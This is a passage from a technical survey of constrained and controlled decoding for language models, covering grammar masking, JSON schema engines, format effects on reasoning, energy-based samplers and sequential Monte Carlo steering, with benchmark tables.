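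CoGate uses the guide only when the guide's confidence exceeds a threshold. One version measures confidence by the guide's highest token probability, the other by entropy, which measures how evenly the distribution is spread. Hu and colleagues tested both versions on six programming models, using tasks where a program succeeds only if it works and avoids a given security flaw. The table shows the success rate with ten attempts per task for the largest model and a medium-sized one.

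| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | StarCoder, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.0 | 29.6 |
| Security fine-tuning of the base model | 43.0 | 31.7 |
| CoSec+ | 44.2 | 32.8 |
| CoGate, highest probability | 49.4 | 32.8 |
| CoGate, entropy | 56.8 | 35.2 |

For StarCoder 7B, the best thresholds were between about 0.5 and 0.7. At a threshold of 0.1, the guide did more harm than good, and above 0.9 it had almost no influence. The benefit also grew at higher sampling temperatures, which flatten the guide's distribution. On StarCoder 7B, the entropy version scored 0.9 points higher than CoSec+ at a temperature of 0.4 and 8.1 points higher at 1.0.

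The gate had mixed results on StarCoder 1B, where the guide was a security-trained copy of the base model. The highest-probability version did worse than CoSec+ on these tasks. The entropy version did better, but on a separate test with familiar kinds of flaw, 37.7 per cent of its programs were secure, compared with 56.4 per cent for CoSec+ and 40.9 per cent for the unguided model.

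## Enforcing grammars, formats and required words

A classifier or guide model makes an attribute more likely but can't guarantee it. To enforce a hard constraint, a program can rule out every token that would make a valid output impossible. This technique, called token masking, needs no training but requires access to the next-token probabilities, so users of a closed model depend on the provider to offer it.

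### Masking invalid tokens

The program allows a token v after the prefix x_<t if at least one continuation of the resulting text satisfies the constraint. It sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero, and the softmax scales up the rest:

q(v | x_<t) = p(v | x_<t) m(v) / Z

Here m(v) is 1 if token v is allowed and 0 otherwise, and Z is the total probability the base model gives to the allowed tokens.

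Suppose the output must be a JSON object with one field, "age", whose value is a positive whole number, and the grammar permits no spaces. Masking then works as follows.

| Text so far | Some allowed tokens | Some blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | `{` and `{"` | `Sure` and `[` |
| `{"` | `a` and `age` | `name` and `}` |
| `{"age` | `"` and `":` | `,` and `}` |
| `{"age":` | `3` and `32` | `thirty` and `"` |
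| `{"age":32` | `5` and `}` | `,` and `"` |
| `{"age":32}` | only the end-of-text token | all others |

A finite automaton can keep track of this format. It has a fixed number of states, such as "inside the field name" or "inside the number", and each character moves it from one state to another. Full JSON allows objects inside objects to any depth, and every opening bracket needs a matching closing one, so a fixed number of states isn't enough. Its rules form a context-free grammar, and the parser that applies them also needs a stack to record which brackets are still open. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), an incremental parser reads the unfinished text and returns the tokens that may come next, and the decoder removes the rest.

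### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

The token `{"` covers two symbols of the JSON grammar, the opening brace and the start of a string. Such tokens complicate masking because a parser normally works on whole symbols, called terminals, which a separate program, the lexer, assembles from characters.

*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) illustrates the problem with two terminals. B is an "a" followed by one or more b's, C is an "a" followed by one or more c's, and the two have to alternate, starting with B. The text can start with the token "aba", since its first two letters complete a B and its last letter can begin a C. The parser has then received only the B, but the mask already has to block the token "b", which would turn the last "a" into a second B in a row. The engine therefore has to track the position inside an unfinished terminal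 as well as the state of the parser.

A simpler engine could accept only tokens that fit inside one terminal. Its output would still be valid, but the model would often have to produce it with an unusual sequence of tokens. In *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024) give the example of a model that prefers to begin a JSON field with a token combining a space and a quotation mark. A naive mask blocks that token, so the model writes a tab instead, followed by other tokens that would normally be unlikely. They measured the effect on accuracy using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with answers in JSON. Mistral 7B solved 41.5 per cent of the problems without a mask, 30.8 per cent with a naive mask and 41.8 per cent with a mask that allowed tokens to span terminals.

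Checking every token in the vocabulary against the parser at every step would be slow. *XGrammar* (2024) does most of this checking in advance, which is possible because the validity of the vast majority of tokens depends only on the top of the parser's stack. Each new grammar therefore takes time to prepare, which becomes a problem when every request has its own tools and formats. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) prepare only the parts of a grammar that the text reaches and reuse parts that different grammars share. They report preparation more than six times as fast as in earlier engines and almost no overall delay. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) also reports generation nearly as fast as without constraints once the preparation is done.

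### What a mask guarantees

If the engine implements the grammar correctly and allows the end-of-text token only after a complete output, every output that finishes has the right form. But a model can keep adding words to a text field until it reaches the length limit, and the result is invalid because it lacks the closing quotation mark and bracket. In *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), a mask raised the share of valid outputs from 65 to 96 per cent for JSON and from 51 to 81 per cent for LaTeX. Outputs cut off at the limit are a likely reason that some were still invalid with the mask.

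Output in the right format can still contain false information. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a JSON schema, which describes the required fields and their types. The highest-ranked model, GPT-5.4, matched the schema in 99.3 per cent of its responses, but only 80 per cent of its values were exactly right, and only 47 per cent of its responses contained no error. The scoring is strict, and counts "United States" as wrong where the answer key has "American", but the best score by any model also fell from 83 per cent of values right on ordinary text to 24 per cent on long meeting transcripts. The models saw the schema only in the prompt, so a mask could have prevented the few malformed responses, but not a wrong nationality in a field that accepts any text.

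### How well the engines work

The guarantee also depends on the software. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected almost 10,000 JSON schemas from real applications and tested six constraint engines on them. The table gives the percentage of schemas that each engine accepted and its output then satisfied. The last column counts only the schemas the engine accepted.

| Engine | Function calls | Medium schemas from GitHub | Hard schemas from GitHub | Hard schemas, if accepted |
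|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 90 | 38 | 13 | 13 |
| Guidance | 96 | 69 | 41 | 69 |
| llama.cpp | 95 | 57 | 39 | 63 |
| XGrammar | 93 | 52 | 28 | 41 |
| Outlines | 95 | 29 | 3 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 12 | 9 | 100 |

The open engines all ran with the same small Llama model, while OpenAI's ran with its own, so the last row isn't directly comparable. OpenAI's engine also followed a different policy, rejecting most of the complicated schemas but almost always complying with those it accepted. Outlines did worse than no mask on the harder schemas, mainly because it exceeded the 40-second time limit.

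An engine can also accept a schema but enforce only part of it. In an official test suite covering 45 features of JSON Schema, XGrammar allowed at least one invalid output for 38 features, while Guidance did so for only one. But Guidance failed to process at least one schema for 25 features, compared with three for XGrammar. An application that checks its outputs afterwards may be better off with the more permissive engine, because the model often writes valid output without being forced to.

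Masking doesn't have to slow generation down. On function calls, the median time per token was 15 milliseconds without a mask, 30 with llama.cpp or Outlines, and 6 with Guidance, which skips running the model for some tokens that the grammar already determines. The Guidance project itself hosts the benchmark. The results date from January 2025, and XGrammar in particular has changed a good deal since.

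Commercial services offer different guarantees under similar names. According to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's older JSON mode ensures that the output is valid JSON, while its later structured-output service ensures that it follows a user-supplied schema. In Lee and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's service could also enforce other grammars, such as XML and LaTeX, but the services for Claude and Grok could enforce only JSON.

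### How masking distorts probabilities

Even a correctly implemented mask can produce valid outputs in the wrong proportions. Suppose a text begins with A or B, and the base model then completes it validly or invalidly.

| First token | Base probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Correct conditioning | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

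Half of the base model's valid texts begin with A and half with B, so correct conditioning gives a 50/50 split. Masking keeps the base model's original 90/10 split, because a valid ending is possible after either token and the mask therefore blocks neither. At the next step, the mask forces a valid ending, however unlikely that ending was after A.

Correct conditioning multiplies each token's base probability by c, the probability that the base model, sampling without constraints, would complete a valid text after that token. This is FUDGE's rule with a perfect classifier. As Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, masking replaces c with 1 wherever c is above zero.

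When prompted for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, the model Mixtral produced one about 90 per cent of the time. A mask then restricted its output to a grammar that accepts only 00000 and five-digit strings beginning with 1. Mixtral produced 0 as the first digit about half the time, and after that the mask allowed only zeros. All the masked outputs were grammatical, but only 30 per cent ended in 1, as the prompt requested.

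The distortion is small when the model would probably have complied anyway. If the chances of a valid ending in the table were 0.95 after A and 0.99 after B, correct conditioning would give A a probability of 0.896, almost the same as under masking. Describing the format in the prompt therefore helps even when a mask enforces it.

Repeatedly sampling whole texts can correct the distortion, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that Park and colleagues' adaptive method can take thousands of samples to start converging. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead estimate c directly. The base model first writes 1,000 texts per grammar without a mask. They record the parser and lexer states at every token and label each record by whether the finished text was valid. A small model learns to predict validity from these states and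 the candidate token, and the decoder adds the logarithm of its prediction to the token's logit. Averaged over their grammars, the fuller versions of this correction reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of masking's, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask on and rewards it for the quality of complete outputs.

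### Required words

It is easy to check whether a finished text contains a required word, but a mask can rule out almost no tokens during generation, because the word could still appear later in nearly any unfinished text. If a story has to contain "snow", the mask blocks only the end-of-text token until the word appears. A mask that also accounted for the length limit would force "snow" into the last available position if it hadn't appeared yet, whether or not it made sense there.

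Beam search is a way to plan ahead. At each step it keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, called beams, and at the end it returns the best complete one. Wang and colleagues note that it suits tasks where the output length is fairly predictable, such as translation. Ordinary beam search tends to lose required words, because a partial text that has just added "snow" may be less probable than one that hasn't. *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* (2017) therefore groups beams by how much of the required wording they contain. Texts with "snow" compete only with one another, and the final output comes from the group whose texts contain all the required words. The computation grows in proportion to the number of constraints, although the groups can run in parallel.

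NeuroLogic, a later form of constrained beam search, accepts alternatives such as "snow or snowed" and groups beams by the requirements they have met. Its A*esque version also looks ahead by drafting a short continuation of each candidate and favouring candidates whose drafts make the missing words probable. This helps it choose a sentence that leads naturally to a required word, but the drafts take extra computation and cover only the next few tokens.

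GeLaTo replaces the drafts with an exact calculation on a simpler model. It trains a hidden Markov model on text written by the base model. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a fixed number of states and writes one token in each, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Let T(s, s′) be the probability of moving from state s to s′, and e(s′) the probability of writing the required word there. The chance h_n(s) that the word appears within the next n tokens is then

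h_n(s) = Σ_s′ T(s, s′) [e(s′) + (1 − e(s′)) h_{n−1}(s′)], with h_0(s) = 0

The work grows only with the text's length and the square of the number of states.

For example, suppose the model has one state for weather and one for everything else. It stays in its current state with probability 0.8, and writes "snow" with probability 0.1 in the weather state and never in the other. With two tokens left, the chance of "snow" is 0.14 from the weather state and 0.05 from the other. Suppose the next word could be "clouds", which leads to the weather state, or "taxes", which leads to the other, and the base model gives them equal probability. GeLaTo multiplies each base probability by the matching chance of "snow", which after normalization gives "clouds" 0.74 and "taxes" 0.26. With many tokens left, both chances would be close to 1 and the base model's probabilities would barely change.

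In this way GeLaTo approximates the factor c that masking ignores. A poor hidden Markov model makes the text less natural, but required words still appear, because a token that makes the constraint impossible gets a factor of zero. Ctrl-G extends the method to any constraint that a finite automaton can express, including phrases in a set order or a limit on the number of words. Özgü and colleagues object that training a simplified copy of the base model takes a lot of resources, and that the method supports only some constraints. JSON with unlimited nesting, for instance, needs a stack, which a finite automaton lacks.

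### Whether formats harm reasoning

Developers often want a model to reason about a problem and return the result as JSON. Tam and colleagues found in 2024 that models reasoned less well when they had to answer in a specific format. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over several prompt wordings.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON with a given schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
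| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

These losses came from instructions in the prompt, without a mask. Tam and colleagues also report that a program could not read 60 per cent of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON outputs on GSM8K because of errors in them. Broken formatting, which a mask would have prevented, probably caused much of that model's drop. It can't explain the result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose JSON was almost always valid.

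Masking itself may not be what made JSON mode do worst in most of their reasoning tests. On a task that involves joining the last letters of several names, every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not help. With a service that enforces a schema, GPT-4o mini did slightly better on all three reasoning tasks than with format instructions alone, for instance 91.7 per cent against 87.2 on GSM8K, though free text was still ahead on two of the three. On classification tasks, where the answer is one of a few labels, JSON mode matched or beat free text in many cases.

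Lee and colleagues separated the two possible causes by using the same prompts with and without a mask. They tested six open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, in four formats. Average accuracy was 61.5 per cent in free text, 57.3 when the prompt requested a format and 55.7 when a mask also enforced it. The request accounted for 4.2 points of the loss and the mask for 1.6. A format request probably lowers accuracy partly by shortening the written reasoning. Of the formatted responses, 71 per cent were shorter than their free-text counterparts, and correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most.

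Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) are more favourable to masking. In *Constrained Decoding*, they prove that, for a given prompt and given reasoning, a mask can't lower the probability of the correct answer as long as the constraint permits that answer. Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by Z, which is at most 1, so the probability of a valid output can't fall. This result is compatible with the distortion described above. If the correct output in the two-branch example is B with a valid ending, masking raises its probability only from 0.09 to 0.10, while correct conditioning would raise it to 0.50.

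In their experiments with eleven open models, masking consistently matched or beat unmasked generation with the same prompt and format. When models first reasoned freely and then converted the result to JSON in a second step, masking during the second step raised accuracy on the last-letter task by 1.1 to 2.7 points. Geng and colleagues had found similar small gains on three reasoning tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

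Nguyen and colleagues' result conflicts with Lee and colleagues' partly because the two groups score answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if a program can't extract it from the required format, while Lee and colleagues try to recover the answer from malformed text. Masking looks better under the stricter rule, which is the relevant one for software that needs valid JSON. The more lenient rule is a better test of whether masking impairs reasoning, and under it the average effect is small but negative.

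Some combinations of model and format can still fail badly. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, three newer closed models in Lee and colleagues' study, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt requested a format and no mask enforced it. But with a mask for XML, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points, because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Its results stayed near normal with a JSON mask, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its training for structured output had concentrated on JSON.

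The most dependable remedy is letting the model reason before applying any format. Lee and colleagues had models answer in free text, then rewrite the answer in a second call. Compared with a single formatted response, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened it in two. It also roughly doubled the number of tokens. Hidden reasoning before the formatted response helped in 43 combinations and hurt in 11. Neither remedy fully restored the quality of essays and other open-ended writing in LaTeX.

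A more efficient version does everything in one response. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, which switches on the mask. Nguyen and colleagues found that this added fewer than 15 tokens. XGrammar-2 applies the same idea to software agents. The model writes freely until it names a tool, must then follow the grammar for that tool's inputs, and writes freely again afterwards.

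Masks can also enforce known properties of the answer. For instance, joining the last letters of four names must give exactly four letters. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, such constraints gave more consistent gains than enforcing the format alone. Constraining the reasoning is riskier. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped in mathematics, but it lowered one 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems by 6.6 points.

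## Sampling and scoring whole texts

Masks, classifiers and guide models all settle each word before the rest of the text exists, so they can favour words that don't suit what comes later. In the two-branch example, masking favours A although A rarely leads to a valid ending. *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) gives a more natural example, in which GPT-2 XL had to write a sentence between "Arnold was scared of cats" and "Arnold dumped his girlfriend". Working from left to right, with only the first sentence as context, it wrote "He was afraid of the dark". The paper's method, COLD, adjusts all the words of the sentence together and takes the ending into account. It produced "He had girlfriend who was a cat lover", which is missing an "a" but explains the break-up.

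### An energy for each text

Methods of this kind give every complete text x a single number, its energy, which is lower for better texts:

U(x) = −ln p(x) + Σ_i λ_i U_i(x)

The first term is low for text that the base model finds natural. Each U_i measures how badly the text violates requirement i, and λ_i is the control strength. An energy-based model then samples texts with probability

π(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z

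If there is only one requirement, with energy −ln p(a|x) and strength 1, this is Bayes' rule again. LatentOps uses the same construction for latent vectors.

The constant Z is again a sum over far too many texts to compute, but comparing two texts doesn't require it. A text with energy 30 is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as one with energy 32. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) relies on such comparisons. It starts from any text, repeatedly proposes a change, and accepts or rejects it so that, in the long run, each text turns up in proportion to its probability. Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) point out in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* that a sampler proposing random changes would reject nearly all of them. Several methods therefore use the gradient of the energy to find promising changes.

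### Following the gradient with COLD and MuCoLa

Gradients need continuous quantities, and words are discrete. COLD represents each position in the text by a full list of logits, one per vocabulary word, and feeds the model the correspondingly weighted average of word embeddings. It then updates all positions at once by Langevin dynamics:

y ← y − η ∇E(y) + ε

Here y is the whole list of logits, E is the energy extended to such blends of words, η is the step size and ε is random noise. The noise keeps the updates from settling in one low-energy text, and if it is suitably chosen and the steps shrink, the updates produce samples in proportion to exp(−E). For the story about Arnold, the energy is lower for sentences that follow naturally from the opening, make the given ending probable and share words with that ending.

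Qin and colleagues ran 2,000 updates per sample, drew 16 samples and used GPT-2 to pick the most natural one in context. On a related task, generating one sample took 33.6 seconds.

The last step turns the logits back into words. Taking the top word at each position can give disfluent text, so COLD picks the token with the highest logit in y from the base model's k most probable next tokens. In the story task k was 2, so apart from some added keywords, the 2,000 updates could only affect which of the base model's top two tokens was chosen at each position. Raising k to 100 gave the updates more influence, but the grammar rating fell from 4.38 to 3.80 out of 5 and overall coherence didn't improve, so much of COLD's fluency comes from this left-to-right filter.

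COLD included more of the required words than NeuroLogic, the constrained beam search (94.5 per cent against 91.0), but its text was less fluent, with a perplexity of 55 against 29. Given the words "hand", "sink", "soap" and "wash", it generated "The sink soap is a hand wash soap made from natural ingredients".

*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduced MuCoLa, which represents each position by an embedding instead of one logit per vocabulary word. An embedding has far fewer numbers, so it needs less memory. On the largest processor Kumar and colleagues tried, the logit version ran out of memory beyond 20 tokens, while MuCoLa could handle 500. After each update, MuCoLa replaces every vector with the nearest real word embedding. Without this projection, most low-energy results were garbled, because the model gave high scores to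 vectors that didn't correspond to any word.

MuCoLa also sets its control strengths automatically. The user specifies a limit, such as a toxicity probability below 0.01. The strength rises while the text exceeds the limit and falls towards zero once the text is within it, leaving only the base model's term in the energy. In the toxicity test described earlier, MuCoLa produced at least one toxic continuation for 8.8 per cent of prompts, compared with 11.8 per cent for DExperts, and its perplexity was 29.9, compared with 38.2.

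MuCoLa took 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary decoding to generate a text, with up to 250 updates per text, and the user had to set the length in advance. At 50 tokens, many texts ended in repetition, to which language models often assign high probability. MuCoLa failed about 90 per cent of the time when it had to produce a positive text containing a typically negative word, or the reverse.

### The step back to discrete words

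Neither method samples from its intended distribution. COLD's updates explore all possible blends of words, and the probabilities of blends are a poor guide to those of actual sentences. MuCoLa stays on real words, but its updates use only the gradient at each word, which doesn't determine how the energies of different words compare.

A two-word vocabulary illustrates the second fault. The words have embeddings 0 and 1 and energies 0 and 3, and the energy curve is flat at both points. The first word should appear 95 per cent of the time. But the gradient is zero at both words, so only the noise moves the vector, and it is equally likely to carry the vector across the midpoint in either direction. MuCoLa would therefore produce each word half the time.

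Du and colleagues confirmed the problem on a toy language model small enough for exact calculation. COLD's distribution was far from the target. MuCoLa's was never correct but came close for some step sizes, which may explain why MuCoLa works better in practice. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) had already criticized MuCoLa's projection. Its remedy assumes that the regions nearest to each word all have the same Gaussian volume, which Du and colleagues consider unrealistic.

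The standard correction, due to Metropolis and Hastings, is to accept a proposed change from x to x′ with probability

min(1, π(x′) q(x|x′) / [π(x) q(x′|x)])

where q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. In the two-word example, the sampler would accept every move to the better word and only 5 per cent of moves away from it (e⁻³), which restores the correct proportions. For MuCoLa, q itself is too expensive to compute, since it requires an integral over all the noisy vectors that project to the same words. Du and colleagues therefore replace the projection with a random choice among real words, in which words closer to the result of the gradient step are more probable. These probabilities are easy to calculate. In their experiments, the corrected samplers generally wrote more fluent text and met the control targets better.

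### BOLT keeps the left-to-right order

Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *BOLT*, avoid the conversion problem by letting the base model write real words throughout. At position t, BOLT adds an adjustable list of biases b_t to the logits z_t:

z_t + (1 − t/L) b_t

where L is the length of the text. The biases have less weight towards the end because earlier changes already affect later words. BOLT writes a complete text by taking the highest-scoring token each time, computes its energy, adjusts all the biases to lower that energy, and writes the text again. It stops when the text meets the requirement or after a set number of rounds.

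Gradients cannot pass through the choice of the top token. BOLT uses a common workaround, the straight-through estimator, which feeds the model the chosen token but calculates the gradient as if the choice had been continuous. The gradient is only approximate, but the energy is always calculated for a text that the model could write. BOLT searches for one low-energy text and does not sample texts in the proportions that their energies determine.

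Liu and colleagues compared the methods on sentiment, with 1,800 texts from each. Mix&Match is an MCMC method that changes words directly, without gradients.

| Method | Intended sentiment | Perplexity | Tokens per second | Judged most fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 55.1% | 9.1 | 2.0 | – |
| MuCoLa | 86.6% | 11.4 | 0.8 | 10.0% |
| Mix&Match | 85.0% | 66.8 | 1.6 | 15.6% |
| BOLT | 80.1% | 8.1 | 13.8 | 74.4% |

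Perplexity doesn't show the difference between MuCoLa and BOLT because repetitive text, such as MuCoLa's "The chicken, is a perfect, and very, very, very, very", scores well. BOLT's advantage shrank when each sentence had to contain four or five given words. It included 99.2 per cent of them but needed many more rounds, and its perplexity of 34.6 was worse than COLD's 18.6 and MuCoLa's 25.9. Lorandi and Belz later re-tested BOLT and found its control much weaker.

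*Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* independently tested two other methods in this family, and neither did well. MuCoCo, a predecessor of MuCoLa without the noise, produced the intended sentiment in 75.4 per cent of texts at a perplexity of 382. Mix&Match reached 82.8 per cent at a perplexity of 65, roughly the same as GeDi, which does not need to revise its text repeatedly.

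### Weighting many drafts

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) also targets whole texts, but it needs no gradients and writes from left to right. It extends many drafts in parallel, weights them by how good they are so far, and replaces poor drafts with copies of good ones. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) applied SMC to large language models, using an amount of computation similar to that of beam search.

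The weights come from importance sampling, which corrects for having drawn texts from the wrong distribution. If the target is proportional to p(x)Φ(x), where Φ scores the requirement, and the drafts come from a distribution q, each draft receives the weight

w(x) = p(x) Φ(x) / q(x)

The weight of a valid text written under a mask is the product of Z over all steps. Here Z is the total base probability of the allowed tokens at a step, which applying the mask already computes.

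In the two-branch example, both first tokens are allowed, so Z is 1 at the first step. At the second step, Z is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Out of 100 masked drafts, about 90 begin with A, each with weight 0.1, and about 10 begin with B, each with weight 0.9. The weights in each group add up to about 9, so choosing a draft in proportion to its weight gives the correct 50/50 split.

The correction needs enough drafts. With ten, 35 per cent of runs contain no B, and weighting cannot add it. Averaged over runs, B would come out 38 per cent of the time, which is closer to the correct 50 per cent than masking's 10 per cent but still too low. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that the number of drafts needed grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in rejection sampling.

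Plain importance sampling completes all the drafts before applying the weights, so it uses as much computation on poor drafts as on good ones. SMC instead repeatedly extends every draft by a token, multiplies the draft's weight by the factor for that token, and then resamples, drawing a new set of drafts from the old one in proportion to the weights. Good drafts may be copied several times, and each copy continues differently.

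Resampling too often would leave many near-identical drafts. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) describes the usual rule, which is to resample only when the effective sample size falls below a chosen share of the number of drafts:

N_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For the 100 drafts above, N_eff is 18²/9 = 36, so they are equivalent to about 36 equally weighted drafts. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same algorithm to sample from a different target, a combination of several language models.

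### Checks too slow for every token

SMC can use checks that are too slow for a mask, such as running a program, because it tests only the drafts it keeps rather than the whole vocabulary at each step. Loula and colleagues used SMC on four tasks: stating a planning goal in a formal language, designing drug-like molecules, writing data-science code and writing database queries. For the data-science code, they ran each unfinished program after every complete line and gave it a weight of zero if it crashed. They used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 for this task and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models for the others.

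The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The weighted methods use ten drafts. "Final check" is a form of best-of-n sampling, which generates n complete texts and favours those that score best.

| Method | Goals | Molecules | Data science | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Mask | 0.09 | 0.19 | – | 0.56 |
| Mask and final check | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | 0.58 |
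| The same with importance weights | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| SMC | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

The data-science task had no mask, so there the importance weights and the final check amount to the same thing.

With the same number of drafts, SMC did better in all four tasks than importance sampling that checked drafts only at the end, though only slightly for queries. SMC takes slightly more computation per draft because it runs its checks throughout, but this rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. In three of the tasks, SMC used a tenth as many drafts and still did at least as well.

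Most of the gain came from the checks and from resampling. Correcting the mask's distortion had little effect, and the effect was not significant for goals or molecules when the check was also used. The distortion, though striking in the two-branch example, thus seems modest in these tasks. Loula and colleagues suggest that it may be worse in ordinary prose.

### Learning which drafts will succeed

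Resampling halfway through helps only if an unfinished draft already shows whether it is promising. A program may crash at line three, but a story's final verdict on toxicity may depend on its last sentence. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a network to estimate future success. This twist function ψ has the ideal value

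ψ*(x_≤t) = E[φ(x) | x begins with x_≤t]

where φ(x) is the score of the finished text and the average runs over the base model's own continuations. In the two-branch example, ψ* is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B, so SMC can rebalance the drafts before writing any endings.

If φ(x) is p(a|x), this is exactly the quantity that FUDGE's prefix classifier estimates, and Zhao and colleagues list FUDGE's training method as one way to learn a twist. The difference lies in what happens when the estimate is wrong. FUDGE writes a single text, and an error in the classifier changes the result for good. Twisted SMC multiplies a draft's weight at each step by

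[p(x_t | x_<t) / q(x_t | x_<t)] · ψ(x_≤t) / ψ(x_<t)

and uses the true score φ(x) in place of ψ at the last step. The earlier estimates then cancel, so a poor twist wastes drafts but doesn't change the target, which the method still approaches as the number of drafts grows.

Their contrastive training method raises ψ on the beginnings of texts sampled from the target and lowers it on beginnings that the current twist overweights. They compared it with FUDGE's method by using each twist to adjust next-token probabilities directly and measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target. The divergence was 1.1 with the contrastive method and 3.2 with FUDGE's for toxic stories, 0.55 against 1.0 for one-star reviews, and 24 against 61 for 15-token passages leading up to a given continuation. Fine-tuning a model towards the target with DPG did about as well as the contrastive method on toxic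 stories and better on the passages, with a divergence of 13. The base models were small, a 33-million-parameter story model and GPT-2 Medium.

In another test, stories counted only if a classifier gave them more than a 99 per cent probability of being toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of drafts to find one. SMC with a learned twist eventually sampled almost exactly from the target, even with drafts from the unmodified base model. Letting the twist also guide each token reduced the number of drafts by orders of magnitude. Resampling then made no difference, so a sufficiently good prefix classifier can make it unnecessary.

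Training a twist for each requirement takes a lot of compute. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) avoids this training with a reward-guided version of SMC that needs no additional networks.

### Small models with hand-written checks

*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) replaces the learned twist with short Python programs. The system writes replies for English learners, and each reply must contain a given construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". While a reply is unfinished, a rule that takes little compute rewards drafts that contain the word "enjoy". Once the reply is complete, a grammatical parser checks the whole construction. The system returns the draft with the highest weight.

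With a detailed prompt, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2 used the right construction in 58 per cent of replies with one draft per reply, and in 98 per cent with eight. An earlier system, which prompted the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and regenerated unsuitable replies, had reached 96 per cent. When the small model was restricted to about 3,400 word forms that elementary learners know, its success rate with four drafts fell from 95 to 85 per cent, but with eight drafts it reached 94 per cent.

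McCurdy and colleagues also compared SMC with two simpler methods that used the same number of drafts. Best-of-n is a weak baseline because it picks the text with the highest probability under the model, whether or not that text contains the construction. Rejection sampling with the same final grammar check is a fairer test of the early rules, and they report similar trends in that comparison.

In a second experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was asked for up to six constructions in one reply. Glandorf and colleagues had earlier trained FUDGE classifiers for the same 29 constructions. The figures are the percentages of requested constructions that appeared in the replies.

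| Method | One requested | Three requested | Six requested | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 81.6 | 65.7 | 65.3 | 69.1 |
| SMC, 1 draft | 63.1 | 48.0 | 38.2 | 49.2 |
| SMC, 4 drafts | 79.8 | 60.7 | 60.3 | 67.5 |
| SMC, 8 drafts | 82.5 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 71.6 |
| SMC, 32 drafts | 86.6 | 74.3 | 68.2 | 78.1 |

SMC needed eight drafts to overtake FUDGE, which writes only one, so the result doesn't show that SMC is better for the same computation. But unlike FUDGE, it needs no labelled examples or classifier training. GPT-5.4 wrote the checking programs, though the researchers revised eight by hand after seeing poor results, which probably helped SMC's scores. When SMC used 32 drafts, a judge model rated its replies more grammatical than FUDGE's (4.5 against 2.8 out of 5) but less rich in content (3.0 against 4.3). Both differences also appeared when SMC used a single draft,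 so they probably come from the set-up and not from the steering.

Writing more drafts also takes longer. With 32 drafts, Llama 3.1 8B produced 60 words per minute, slower than the 70 to 90 that learners typically read, while the smaller models stayed above 100.

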